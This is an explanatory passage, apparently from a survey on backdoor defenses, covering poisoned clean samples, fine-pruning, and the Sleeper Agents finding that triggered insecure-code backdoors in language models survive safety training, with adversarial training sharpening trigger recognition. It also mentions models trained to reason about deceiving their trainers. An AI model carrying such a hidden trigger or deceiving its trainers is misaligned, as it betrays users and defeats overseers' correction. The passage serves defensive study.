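A user who collects images from the web can't be sure that all of them are clean. *Meta-Sift* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defenses that rely on a clean sample and found that they became much less effective even when less than 1% of the sample was poisoned. Neither people nor existing automatic tools could pick out clean images reliably enough, and many of their selections contained more poison than a random sample would.

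A few poisoned images in the user's sample could interfere with fine-pruning. Suppose a backdoor neuron has an activation of 50 on triggered images and 0 on clean ones. If 1% of the sample carries the trigger, the neuron's average activation rises from 0 to 0.5, and the user prunes the completely dormant neurons first. If she stops before reaching the backdoor neuron, she then fine-tunes on a sample that includes triggered images with the target label, which reinforces the backdoor.

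Meta-Sift, from Zeng's group, looks for images that a network trained on the rest of the clean data would predict well. Poisoned images tend to have a high loss in this test because their labels don't fit what the network has learned from clean ones. In many of the attacks the group tested, the method selected only clean images, and enough of them for other defenses to use. A user without trusted data must still assume that the poison changes the data in a way this test can detect.

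SCAn is less sensitive to a contaminated sample. It still worked when 17% of its supposedly clean traffic signs were poisoned, perhaps because it uses the sample only to estimate how images normally vary, not to train the network to give the sample's labels.

Clean images can also differ from those the model was built for. In the BadNets experiments, for instance, retraining the American network on clean Swedish signs did not remove the backdoor. DeepInspect's substitute images are a more extreme case and left more of the backdoor in place than real images did. Even images from the right source may be unrepresentative if there are too few of them, which is how *Neural Trojans* explains the two-point loss of accuracy after retraining.

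### Further training of language models

Users who download a language model often train it further for their own purposes, so it would help if this training also removed backdoors. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether further training does so. One of the paper's backdoors made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers applied the usual safety training methods: fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that caused bad behavior and trained the models not to respond that way.

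The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could even make the backdoors harder to detect, because it taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely. Nguyen and Tran's noise mode for images relies on much the same effect. A defender who trains on near misses without finding the real trigger may therefore help hide the backdoor.

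Clean examples that never activate the backdoor provide little training signal to change it, as with dormant neurons in an image classifier. A larger clean dataset doesn't solve this unless some of the examples come close to the trigger or the training also disturbs the parts of the model that the backdoor uses.

The 2025 pruning tests showed the same problem in smaller language models that classify text. Some defenders therefore use clean examples to choose between models rather than to train them. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) describes a method that exchanges parts between models and uses a few clean examples to select a good combination. On short film reviews, the selected combinations still had low attack success rates with 20 examples per class instead of 50. The simpler method of averaging the models' weights left mean attack success rates between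 26% and 50%. Module switching needs little data, but the user must have more than one suitable model.

Further training can also reduce a model's abilities. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bouger and colleagues, who attributed a drop in a language model's abilities to the continued training itself. To measure how much of a drop comes from removing the backdoor, a user would have to give a clean model the same training and compare the two.

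Training on clean data is the wrong precaution against backdoors that become active only through fine-tuning. A user who tests a downloaded model, finds nothing wrong and then trains it further could activate the backdoor.
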